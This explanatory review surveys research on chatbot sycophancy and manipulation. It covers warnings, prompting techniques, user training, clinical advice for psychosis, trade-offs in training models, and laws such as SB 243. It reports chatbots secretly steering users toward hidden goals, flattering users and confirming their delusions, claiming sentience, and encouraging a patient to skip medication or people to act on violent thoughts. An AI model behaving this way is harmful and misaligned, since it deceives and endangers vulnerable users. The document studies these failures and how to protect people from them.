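People may forget a warning before a chatbot starts to manipulate them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) therefore built an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful goal. For some, the interface marked manipulative language, explained how each tactic works and kept track of the chatbot's hidden incentives. These participants moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than those who used an ordinary chat window.

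Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. These people read the short tags on individual messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat. One had felt pushed by the chatbot without knowing how, and said the tags "made it more apparent".

The early version could flag 17 tactics, including flattery, but the flattery served a hidden goal that the interface also exposed. The result therefore does not show that flagging flattery would help when the chatbot has no goal beyond agreeing. The 78% also cannot be compared directly with the reductions from simpler warnings, because the chatbots and topics differed.

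*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, with about 150 people in five groups. It tested warnings shown before or during a conversation with a manipulative chatbot, with or without an extra step meant to make people stop and think. None of the warnings made people report more awareness of manipulation, but a warning during the conversation, without the extra step, reduced how often they complied with the chatbot. This result needs to be replicated because each group had only about 30 people. It is the reverse of the banner experiment, where perceptions changed more clearly than influence. If the result holds up, researchers cannot use people's opinions of a chatbot to judge whether a warning has protected them.

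### Why agreement may be harder to resist

The experiments differ in many ways, so no single explanation is certain. The most obvious difference is whether the chatbot agreed with participants. Orchinik and Rand's participants mostly faced a chatbot that opposed them, so a warning could prompt them to prepare counterarguments. In the banner experiment the chatbot agreed with people, who would have had to argue against their own views.

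Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much people silently argued back, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their results imply that a policy's supporter who was told that the chatbot was trying to influence her would still argue back less than an opponent who was not told. Someone whose initial support was 75 out of 100 and who saw this disclosure would average about 3.6, compared with about 4.0 for someone who began at 25 and did not see it.

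Their experiment also comes closest to testing both kinds of chatbot. Initial attitudes averaged about 50, so many participants already supported the policy when the disclosure told them that the chatbot would try to increase their support. The researchers report no significant evidence that the disclosure's effect on anger or counterarguing depended on initial support. They do not report the same test for attitudes, the outcome that matters here, but their data are public, so someone else could run it. Even that test would be imperfect, because a chatbot that campaigns for a policy differs from one that supports whatever the user says.

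The warnings also differed in whether they suggested a motive. The persuasion warnings described a chatbot that someone might be using to change people's minds, and people often resist when they sense such a motive. The sycophancy banners described a tendency to agree, without suggesting that anyone stood to gain from it. The chatbot in the banner experiment did have instructions to take the user's side, but no banner disclosed them. A warning that a chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong" also gives little help to a user who is sure she is right. She can believe the warning and still think that, this time, the chatbot agrees because she has a good case.

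Vagueness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning was also vague. It described what language models can do without saying that the participants' chatbot would do it. But those participants could see that the chatbot was pushing one side, while a chatbot that agrees with users gives them much less reason to suspect it.

Participants in a study by Rathje and colleagues tended to see bias only in the chatbot that disagreed with them. Rathje and colleagues call this "blindness to sycophantic AI" (quoted in Hedrih). People seem to judge a source's bias partly by how much it disagrees with them, so a source that shares their view looks accurate. To detect flattery, a user would have to notice which objections the chatbot had left out, and the user may not know those objections.

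Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may also fail because of the third-person effect, people's tendency to think others are more easily influenced than they are. People act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible to it. A demonstration might be more convincing. For example, the chat window could show a parent who distrusts a vaccine that the same chatbot had just agreed with her neighbour, who trusts it.

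Another possible explanation is that agreement influences people partly through feelings that a warning does not change. Neither sycophancy banner detectably changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. If that feeling made them more confident that they had behaved well, it could have kept doing so even after they rated the chatbot as more biased, just as insincere flattery can still please people who see through it. This explanation fits quarrels better than political discussions, where Rathje's results suggest that the influence comes from one-sided facts rather than validation.

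A warning also cannot supply what the chatbot leaves out. A user who discounts everything an agreeable chatbot says about a quarrel might still not hear the other person's point of view. People who argue with a chatbot at least hear the opposing case and can weigh it against their own.

Some of the difference could come from how people want to appear. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to persuade her may not want to admit that it succeeded, so she may underreport how much she changed her mind. A user whose chatbot agreed with her has no change of mind to hide. This explanation is less likely for Orchinik and Rand's first experiment because it included a decision about a $100 donation, but that decision was only one of five items in the measure. Both persuasion experiments also took their final measurements right after the conversation. A warning might fade from memory, or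 people might stop reading it after seeing it many times.

If warnings do mainly reduce a chatbot's influence when it disagrees with the user, they could backfire. The informed user in Chandra's simulations discounted the chatbot's agreement and took its disagreement seriously, but warned people may be doing nearly the opposite. Suppose the parent reads that chatbots can be biased, and then one correctly tells her the vaccine is safe. The warning would give her a reason to dismiss the correction. If the chatbot agreed with her fears instead, the warning might hardly affect her. Over many conversations, the warning could therefore make her false belief harder to correct.

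Nobody has shown that this happens. Orchinik and Rand studied political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. They also recommend testing whether warnings weaken beneficial persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar concern about governments that use chatbots to inform the public, because people who saw the disclosure were less persuaded by the campaign and judged it more harshly.

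### One warning, two chatbots

To find out why the results differ, researchers could test the same warning with an agreeing and an opposing chatbot. They would recruit people who lean one way on an issue, for example between 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale, so that everyone had room to move in either direction. They would randomly assign each person to an agreeing, opposing or neutral chatbot, with or without a warning beforehand. The warning would have to be accurate for both slanted chatbots, such as "This chatbot may present only one side of the issue." Participants would rate their attitude and certainty before the conversation, after it and a month later.

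The neutral chatbot would make it possible to calculate how much of the influence a warning removed:

influence removed = (agreeing − neutral, no warning) − (agreeing − neutral, warning)

Each term is the average change in a group's attitude. Suppose that, without a warning, people become 3 points more extreme with the agreeing chatbot and do not change with the neutral one. If the warning cuts the 3 points to 2 and leaves the neutral group unchanged, it has removed a third of the influence. The researchers could make the same calculation for the opposing chatbot, counting movement toward its side. If the warning removed half of the opposing chatbot's influence and almost none of the agreeing one's, the difference in sides would best explain the earlier results. If it removed similar shares of both, those results would have to come from differences in the wording of the warnings, the topics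 or the measures.

Adding a second warning could separate the effect of disclosing an intention from the effect of describing a general tendency. Some users of the agreeing chatbot would read that chatbots tend to agree with people, and others would read that someone had instructed this one to agree with them. Both warnings would be true, but only the second would disclose an intention, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card did.

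Such an experiment would have to be very large. Suppose that without a warning, the opposing chatbot moves people by 8.4 points and the agreeing one by 2.7, that a warning halves both effects, and that answers vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the warning's effect on the opposing chatbot's influence. They would need about 3,300 per group for the agreeing chatbot, and roughly twice that if they also subtracted the change in the neutral groups. The banner experiment had about 650 people per group.

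## Does training people to use chatbots better correct the bias?

Teachers, researchers and AI companies now offer advice on what to type to avoid flattery from a chatbot, which a warning alone does not provide. Some of this advice does make chatbots' replies less sycophantic. In several trials, training has also changed how people use chatbots, but the trials have not shown that it leaves people with more accurate beliefs after talking to a chatbot that agrees with them.

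### What to type instead

Suppose the parent types, "I'm convinced the HPV vaccine isn't safe for my daughter. They rushed it, didn't they?" She has told the chatbot what she believes, how sure she is and which answer she wants. She could ask instead, "What are the known risks of the HPV vaccine for a 12-year-old, how common is each one, and how do they compare with the risks of going without it?"

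The second version leaves out her opinion, so the chatbot has nothing to agree with. It is also phrased as a question instead of a claim, although a question can still hint at one answer, as "Is the HPV vaccine unsafe?" does.

Users should leave their opinions out of a question but keep the relevant facts, and they can confuse the two. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, describe a Reddit user who advised against telling a chatbot that you felt ill after eating a banana when asking whether bananas are an allergen. The user preferred a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. That question would probably get a more balanced answer, but it omits the symptom, which a doctor would want to know about.

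The parent could then ask for the strongest cases for and against the vaccine, which avoids revealing which side she is on. If she has already given her opinion, she can ask for criticism directly. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* suggests the instruction "push back if my assumptions are wrong".

She might also start a new conversation. A chatbot's replies depend on the earlier messages, so an opinion she gave an hour ago can still affect the answer. Anthropic has found that Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes sycophancy harder to correct once it has started. If the chatbot has a memory of past chats, she would need to switch that off too.

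### Asking instead of telling

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has measured how much a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements that asserted or denied the claim, either plainly, as a belief ("I believe") or as a conviction ("I am convinced"). Some of the beliefs and convictions began with "the user" instead of "I". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 15 on signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement.

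Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher. Prompts phrased as beliefs led to more sycophancy than plain statements, and those phrased as convictions led to slightly more than beliefs. Prompts that used "I believe" led to more sycophancy than those that used "the user believes".

The 24-point difference is hard to interpret. On a 15-point scale it would be 3.6 points, yet the median score was only 1. The scoring may also favour questions, because a reply cannot agree too much with an opinion the user hasn't stated. "Yes, they often do" might count as agreement after a statement but as an ordinary answer after a question, even though the user learns the same thing either way.

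Dubois and colleagues then tested whether software could do the rewriting. Lower figures in the table mean less sycophancy.

| How the model handled a user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as written | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that a second model had made from it | −0.55 |

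Instructing the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level for sycophancy by a factor of about 1.9. Turning the user's statement into a question cut them by a factor of about 2.6, or about 5.4 when a second model did the rewriting. Using a second model may have helped most because the model that answered saw only the question. Changing "I" to "the user" did less than the instruction, perhaps because the prompt still showed whose opinion it was.

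The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary recommends that users ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. It notes that the experiments used single, artificial prompts on questions without a correct answer. For factual questions, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models followed a user's opinion most when the user presented it as shared with the model ("we think") and least when the user attributed it to another AI.

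Telling a model not to be sycophantic gives uneven results. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated a false belief along with their question. An instruction against sycophancy raised the share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points for Qwen, but did not raise it for DeepSeek or Doubao.

### Trials with people

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether people benefit from learning such techniques. Their 60 participants had little experience with chatbots. In each task, participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving an emergency, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. They did two tasks before the training and two after. Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five techniques against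 it, such as leaving out assumptions and asking for criticism and evidence, while the other learned five general tips for writing prompts.

After learning the techniques, people were much less likely to get a reply that ranked one of their wrong choices exactly where they had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the chatbot did not repeat fewer of their wrong choices overall. For example, it might now recommend a compass as the fourth most useful item to someone who had wrongly ranked it second. The researchers detected no gain in the accuracy of final rankings, which tended to be worse when the chatbot had repeated more of a person's errors.

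With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Koyuturk and colleagues had not yet analysed which techniques people used. The techniques may not work well in a long discussion, or people may have watched the video but not applied them.

A lesson can also make people distrust good answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high school students either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

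| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. Across the eight puzzles, students who read the longer text misjudged about 3.4 recommendations on average, compared with 3.0 in the other group, although they felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT. The students saw screenshots, so they could not ask ChatGPT anything or tell it their opinions. The trial therefore tested whether they trusted wrong answers, not whether they could resist a chatbot that agreed with them. Peters and Scharlau found something similar with image classification, where urging people to distrust an AI's advice tended to worsen their performance, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

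Longer training with practice has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils worked on science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt, which sometimes lacked important information. When they used an incomplete prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

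The researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The workshop also did not teach pupils to detect sycophancy. A pupil who has learned to ask for missing information will not necessarily notice when a chatbot is only agreeing with her.

Most research on training provides even less evidence about beliefs. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues gave 592 Australian adults brief lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions, but their main measure was what people intended to ask. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that evidence for training teachers rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. In their own online course for 87 educators, they analysed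 more than 17,000 messages to and from the chatbots that the educators built. These messages show whether teachers apply what they learn, but not whether they resist a chatbot that agrees with them.

### How users notice flattery by themselves

Some people work out their own methods without taking a course. Noshin and colleagues analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised flattery from stock phrases, such as praise for a "beautiful" question. Others tested the chatbot. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it approved them. Users also compared answers from several chatbots, or rephrased a question to see whether the answer changed.

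Proposing a bad idea works only if the user already knows it is bad. The parent does not know whether her fears about the vaccine are justified, so she would do better to vary her wording. She could open two conversations, writing as a worried parent in one and as a confident supporter of the vaccine in the other. If the chatbot agreed with both, she would know that its agreement was weak evidence.

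Some users skipped the compliments and read the rest. This may not protect them, since Rathje's experiments suggest that one-sided facts harden political views more than praise does. A user who ignores "great question" can still accept a list of facts selected to support her views.

Many users do not notice sycophancy, unlike the people who post about it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners used a chatbot to fix errors in machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and led to poor results, yet most users said they had not noticed this sycophancy.

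Other people notice the agreement and like it. In a rough keyword count, about 10% of the Reddit discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9% raised serious concerns. Those who welcomed it included people who were isolated, had low self-esteem or were recovering from trauma. Some said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and one compared it to the unconditional acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. Some people would therefore not use a technique for removing the agreement, although these accounts do not show that it helped more than another kind of support would have. A person in distress may reasonably want comfort, though she could still ask a neutral question before deciding whether to leave her partner.

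### Learning from being fooled

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) argues that people need to experience chatbots' failures, not just read about them, to learn to judge chatbots. He bases this on inoculation research, which has found that practising against weak attacks protects a belief better than reading arguments in its favour. In his courses, students use AI for increasingly serious tasks and encounter invented references, confident mistakes and unwarranted agreement. He reports that they first trust the AI too much, then become frustrated with it, and eventually learn which answers to check.

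Komissarov calls the idea empirically untested for AI, and his evidence is informal observation of his own classes. The best support comes from research on advertisements by Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, whose lesson worked much better after they showed students that a fake expert had just fooled them. However, *AI Watchdog* points out that most evidence for inoculation comes from static media and may not carry over to conversations that mix helpful and manipulative replies.

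The closest trial, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 274 American adults to either watch a video about the history of AI or play a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated good answers and chose between replies to earn a reward. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a particular hotel. The players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the people who watched the video (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96).

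This result is encouraging but does not show that practice works better than description. The video covered different material, so the players may have benefited from the material rather than the practice. The chatbots also tried to persuade people to do something rather than agreeing with what they already thought.

Students may find it harder to learn from a chatbot's undue agreement than from its other mistakes, because agreement seldom feels like a failure. A student who submits an invented reference may be embarrassed when a teacher finds out, but one who hears that an argument was entirely her friend's fault may never learn otherwise. A course would have to reveal the mistake, for instance by having her describe the argument again from her friend's side and read the chatbot's new answer. Researchers could give some students this exercise and others a written explanation of the problem,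 then measure weeks later how each group judges a new dispute after discussing it with an agreeable chatbot.

### Doubting at the right moment

All these techniques require users to suspect they might be wrong. Results from Dubois and colleagues suggest that chatbots flatter users most when the users sound convinced, which is when users see the least reason to ask for the other side. A parent with a mild worry about vaccines might ask a neutral question without any training, while one who is certain they are harmful would be more likely to ask how to get an exemption from the school's vaccine requirement.

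Having an AI to consult may itself reduce doubt. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with questions that the AI usually got wrong. People with access to it admitted ignorance 3% of the time, compared with 44% for people without it. Paying those with access for accuracy raised their figure to only 8%. Knowing about AI does not guarantee caution either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* covers a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

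Few people seem to ask for criticism in ordinary use. *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, from The Decoder, reports that users told Claude how to interact with them in only 30% of nearly 10,000 conversations. The share who asked it to challenge their assumptions was probably smaller, since that was only one such instruction. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* also found that users were slightly less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it had produced something like a document or an app.

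People who do ask for candour may not enjoy it. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. In the policy discussions, it was more likely than the ordinary version to lower people's confidence in their opinions, but people changed their minds about as often with both. The emails were no better. But the participants had not asked for a franker chatbot, and people who choose one might resent it less.

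A user can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance. Many chatbots let people save instructions that apply to every conversation, so on a day when she feels less sure, the parent could save a request for opposing evidence. She would still have to leave it in place when it annoyed her. Developers could also have chatbots rephrase every user's statements as questions, which would help people who never doubt themselves. Dubois and colleagues warn that doing this automatically could change what a user meant or remove reassurance when someone needs it.

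## What can protect users who are already vulnerable?

An instruction to supply opposing evidence helps only users who can weigh that evidence, and psychosis can impair that ability. *Technological folie à deux* suggests that people with mental illness may face greater risks from chatbots, particularly if the illness affects how they revise beliefs or check them against reality. Warnings and lessons also depend on these abilities.

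The trials of warnings and training recruited school pupils and members of the public, so they cannot show whether education would reach someone who is becoming deluded. The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed give some reason for doubt. Based on calculations from the published figures, 60% of the reports from relatives, partners and friends described a loss of insight (awareness of being ill), compared with 22% of those from users themselves. People who lack insight can hardly report lacking it, though relatives may also have written about more severe cases.

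The people around a user may therefore be easier to teach than the user. Doctors will often get involved late. Psychiatric News reported that most of the Vanderbilt patients whom chatbots had apparently made worse were in a first episode of psychosis. Many of them probably had no psychiatrist beforehand.

### What clinicians advise

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends that clinicians ask every patient with new psychosis or unstable moods about chatbots. They should ask how many hours the patient spends using a chatbot, what the patient uses it for, how far the patient trusts it or thinks of it as a person, and whether use increases during sleepless nights, intoxication or stress. Clinician and patient can read parts of the conversations together. The paper also advises limiting chatbot use, sleeping more, reducing drug use and spending more time with people, and suggests teaching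 families to watch for early signs such as withdrawal and mood changes.

Tong and colleagues would add lessons on how sycophancy reinforces a delusion. Shah and Morrin suggest agreeing on a "digital safety care plan" that restricts chatbot access during acute illness, and including advice on safe use in relapse-prevention plans. These proposals are all expert opinion. Shah and Morrin call for research to test them, as does *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*.

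The closest thing to a test is a single case. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks of antipsychotic tablets had helped little. A peer-support worker discovered that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

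His clinicians told him they worried that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk, but they did not argue about whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic programs and can reinforce unsafe beliefs without anyone intending it. He agreed to delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and join an in-person support group. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

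He had also switched from tablets to long-acting injections, so he could no longer skip a daily dose. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that his stability closely followed how reliably he took the injections. The medication may have restored the judgement he needed to use the lessons. If so, education would work better during recovery than at the height of an illness. A trial could test this by giving all patients the usual treatment and randomly assigning some to the lessons as well.

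Some help comes from people who have been through a spiral. CBS News describes one support group for these people and another for their friends and relatives, with over 300 members in total. Members of the first group can speak from the experience of having believed a chatbot and then stopped, which a doctor usually can't.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several laws require chatbots to remind people that they are not talking to a human. The rationale is that people grow attached to a chatbot because they forget what it is. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They cite studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companion was software and became strongly attached anyway.

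Reminding users that a chatbot is not human might even strengthen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Other users get comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could make isolated users lonelier. In the most extreme case, a user might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when reminders help and when chatbots should pause them.

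These arguments concern what could happen, and the paper does not report a trial in which reminders harmed isolated people. The claim that reminders do little has better support. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, and a banner saying so had no measurable effect in the experiment on quarrels.

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human also does not contradict some users' delusions, such as the belief that ChatGPT is a newly awakened machine mind.

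Moore and colleagues would instead stop general-purpose chatbots from claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic or platonic attachment. In the logs they studied, all 19 users received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities, and 15 expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. The restriction would apply even to users who ignore every notice. But nobody has shown that it would prevent spirals, and it would take away a kind of companionship that some people value.

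### Training models to agree less

Chandra and colleagues recommend that developers reduce sycophancy, because in their simulations neither making chatbots truthful nor informing users removed the risk entirely. Newer models seem to reinforce delusions less. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. Each model wrote the next reply for 589 conversation histories, each ending with a message from the user. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original chatbots had, although almost none avoided them completely.

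Part of that improvement is only apparent. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it also did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had selected conversations that went badly, and a new attempt at the same conversation will usually go less badly. The original chatbots may also have had memories and hidden instructions that were missing from the replay. The second run of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer basis for comparison. Neither newer or larger models nor longer reasoning brought steady progress on every kind of behaviour.

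*Lost in Delusion* found that some companies' models confirm users' delusions far more often than others. In the study, a language model played 30 invented characters based on real cases, each in one version with a delusion and one without. Over conversations of 16 turns, the characters' distress rose to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while four freely downloadable models did so in 41% to 61%. A company can therefore build a chatbot that rarely confirms delusions, at least over 16 turns. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of the characters' emotions than GPT-5.5, and such dismissiveness could drive a frightened person to a more agreeable chatbot.

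Less agreeable models may also resist good corrections. If a chatbot has wrongly told a patient that his tablets are dangerous with a common painkiller, it should change its answer when he pastes in the pharmacist's leaflet. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this problem in four small open models. After a model answered a question, they either challenged a correct answer without giving a reason or responded to a wrong one with a reference note containing the evidence. Before any extra training, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers when challenged and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones when shown the note.

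The researchers then trained each model on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply held firm. Three of the four models gave way to empty pressure less often on all four sets of questions. But in nine of those 12 cases, they became worse at accepting evidence, either from a neutral note or from the same note in the user's own words. The worst result was on a fact-checking task, where Llama-3.1-8B gave way to empty pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, but both skills improved in only nine of 16 combinations of model and question set.

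Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used instructions instead of training to make leading models agree with users less. The drop in agreement had a correlation of 0.87 with the drop in acceptance of reliable sources. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports more hopeful results. The two tendencies rose and fell together only when a model had to answer before it could finish reasoning. When models had enough room to reason, they corrected their own mistakes more than they gave in to wrong challenges. The trade-off may therefore be avoidable, but a company can't show that it has avoided it by reporting only how rarely its model gives in.

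### Detecting a delusion in progress

A chatbot could also check for signs of a spiral and change its behaviour when it finds them. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was developing tools to detect distress.

Detecting a user's distress may be easier for models than acting on it. *Lost in Delusion* asked models to assess the user before replying, and they recognised distress in at least 88% of the final turns, whether or not the user had a delusion. Several then failed to act on it. In the crisis phase, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed characters to help in 37% of its replies when they had no delusion, but in only 8% when the same characters were deluded. Assessing distress first made replies safer in ordinary conversations, but not when the character had a delusion.

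The weaker models confirmed delusions less often when they first assessed whether the user was deluded, then wrote guidance on how to respond, and then replied. But some models detected delusions poorly. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the messages that contained only distress, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of real delusions.

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because few users are ill. OpenAI has estimated that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly in a million users, so only 6% of its alarms would be right. Many of the people wrongly flagged would probably be novelists, mystics and people with unusual scientific ideas.

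The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. A novelist flagged by mistake may only get less enthusiastic replies, if the chatbot just becomes more careful about agreeing. It is much worse if a stranger at the company reads the conversation. The Stanford researchers who analysed the chat logs proposed detection filters but acknowledged that privacy concerns could prevent their use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026).

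Long conversations need the most attention. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less when it received more of the earlier conversation. Tests that use only short exchanges would not detect this change.

### Breaks, memory and referral

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. The evidence that such measures work comes mostly from studies of phone use. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a review in which tools that lock people out of an app worked better than notifications, though the lockouts often frustrated users. In one field experiment with 280 people, adding a short wait before an app opened, with the option to cancel, reduced openings by 57% over six weeks. Smartwatch prompts cut screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks.

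People who install such tools usually want to use their phones less, but someone who believes a chatbot has given him a mission may want the opposite. Reminders can also backfire, as they did on the video platform whose bedtime messages kept people up later. Still, a pause at three in the morning could protect sleep even if it changed no beliefs, and lack of sleep can worsen mania. A firm lockout carries a more serious risk: it might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Companies would have to offer another source of help before closing the chat.

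Limits on a single session may fail to protect many of the people at risk, because delusions in Moore's logs often carried over from one short conversation to the next. Switching off the chatbot's memory might weaken that link. This was part of the safety plan for the man who talked to "Noah", but nobody has tested it separately. *DelusionEval* did not include memory and suggests that its results may therefore understate the problem. But a chatbot with no record of earlier nights also cannot detect that a user has not slept for a week.

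Referral connects vulnerable users with people who can judge their situation. Chatbots usually refer users by giving them the number of a crisis line, but many people in Moore's study went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, and the researchers doubt that phone numbers are enough. They suggest that trained responders could review flagged conversations and join the chat directly. This would require many staff, and users would have to accept that a stranger might read their messages. It would also have to cover violence toward others as well as suicide. Users in the study expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of those cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33%.

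### What laws and officials require

California's SB 243 relies mainly on informing users and referring them to help. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for referring users to crisis services if they mention suicide or self-harm. For users whom operators know to be minors, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law changes the product in one respect, by requiring reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

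From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will not show whether anyone got help. The referral rule also does nothing for someone like Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours on an imaginary mathematical discovery, unless they mention harming themselves.

New York took a similar approach in 2025. Pluribus News reports that the state's first law on companion chatbots requires crisis referrals and recurring reminders that the user is not talking to a human.

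A newer New York bill, S9051B, would prohibit AI companions from flattering users under 18, being sycophantic toward them, implying a relationship with them, or misleading them about whether the AI is sentient, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Both houses had passed it by June 2026, but it still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and both the attorney general and affected users could sue companies (Hoodline, 2026).

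The attorney general would also decide how companies must check ages, which could mean collecting more personal data from everyone. The Business Council of New York State objects that the bill defines chatbots too broadly and would in effect shut minors out of useful tools. The ban on sycophancy could be hard to enforce because experts disagree so much about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

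The bill would protect only users under 18 from flattery, but most of the known cases involve adults. The median age in Morrin's reports was 35, and only 13 of the 185 concerned someone under 18. Those reports came from volunteers, so the true share of minors may differ, but a law for minors would not have covered Brooks, Torres or the man with the injections.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", as quoted in *DelusionEval*. They wanted changes to the product itself, for adults as well as children. The letter is not legally binding, but attorneys general can sue companies under existing laws.

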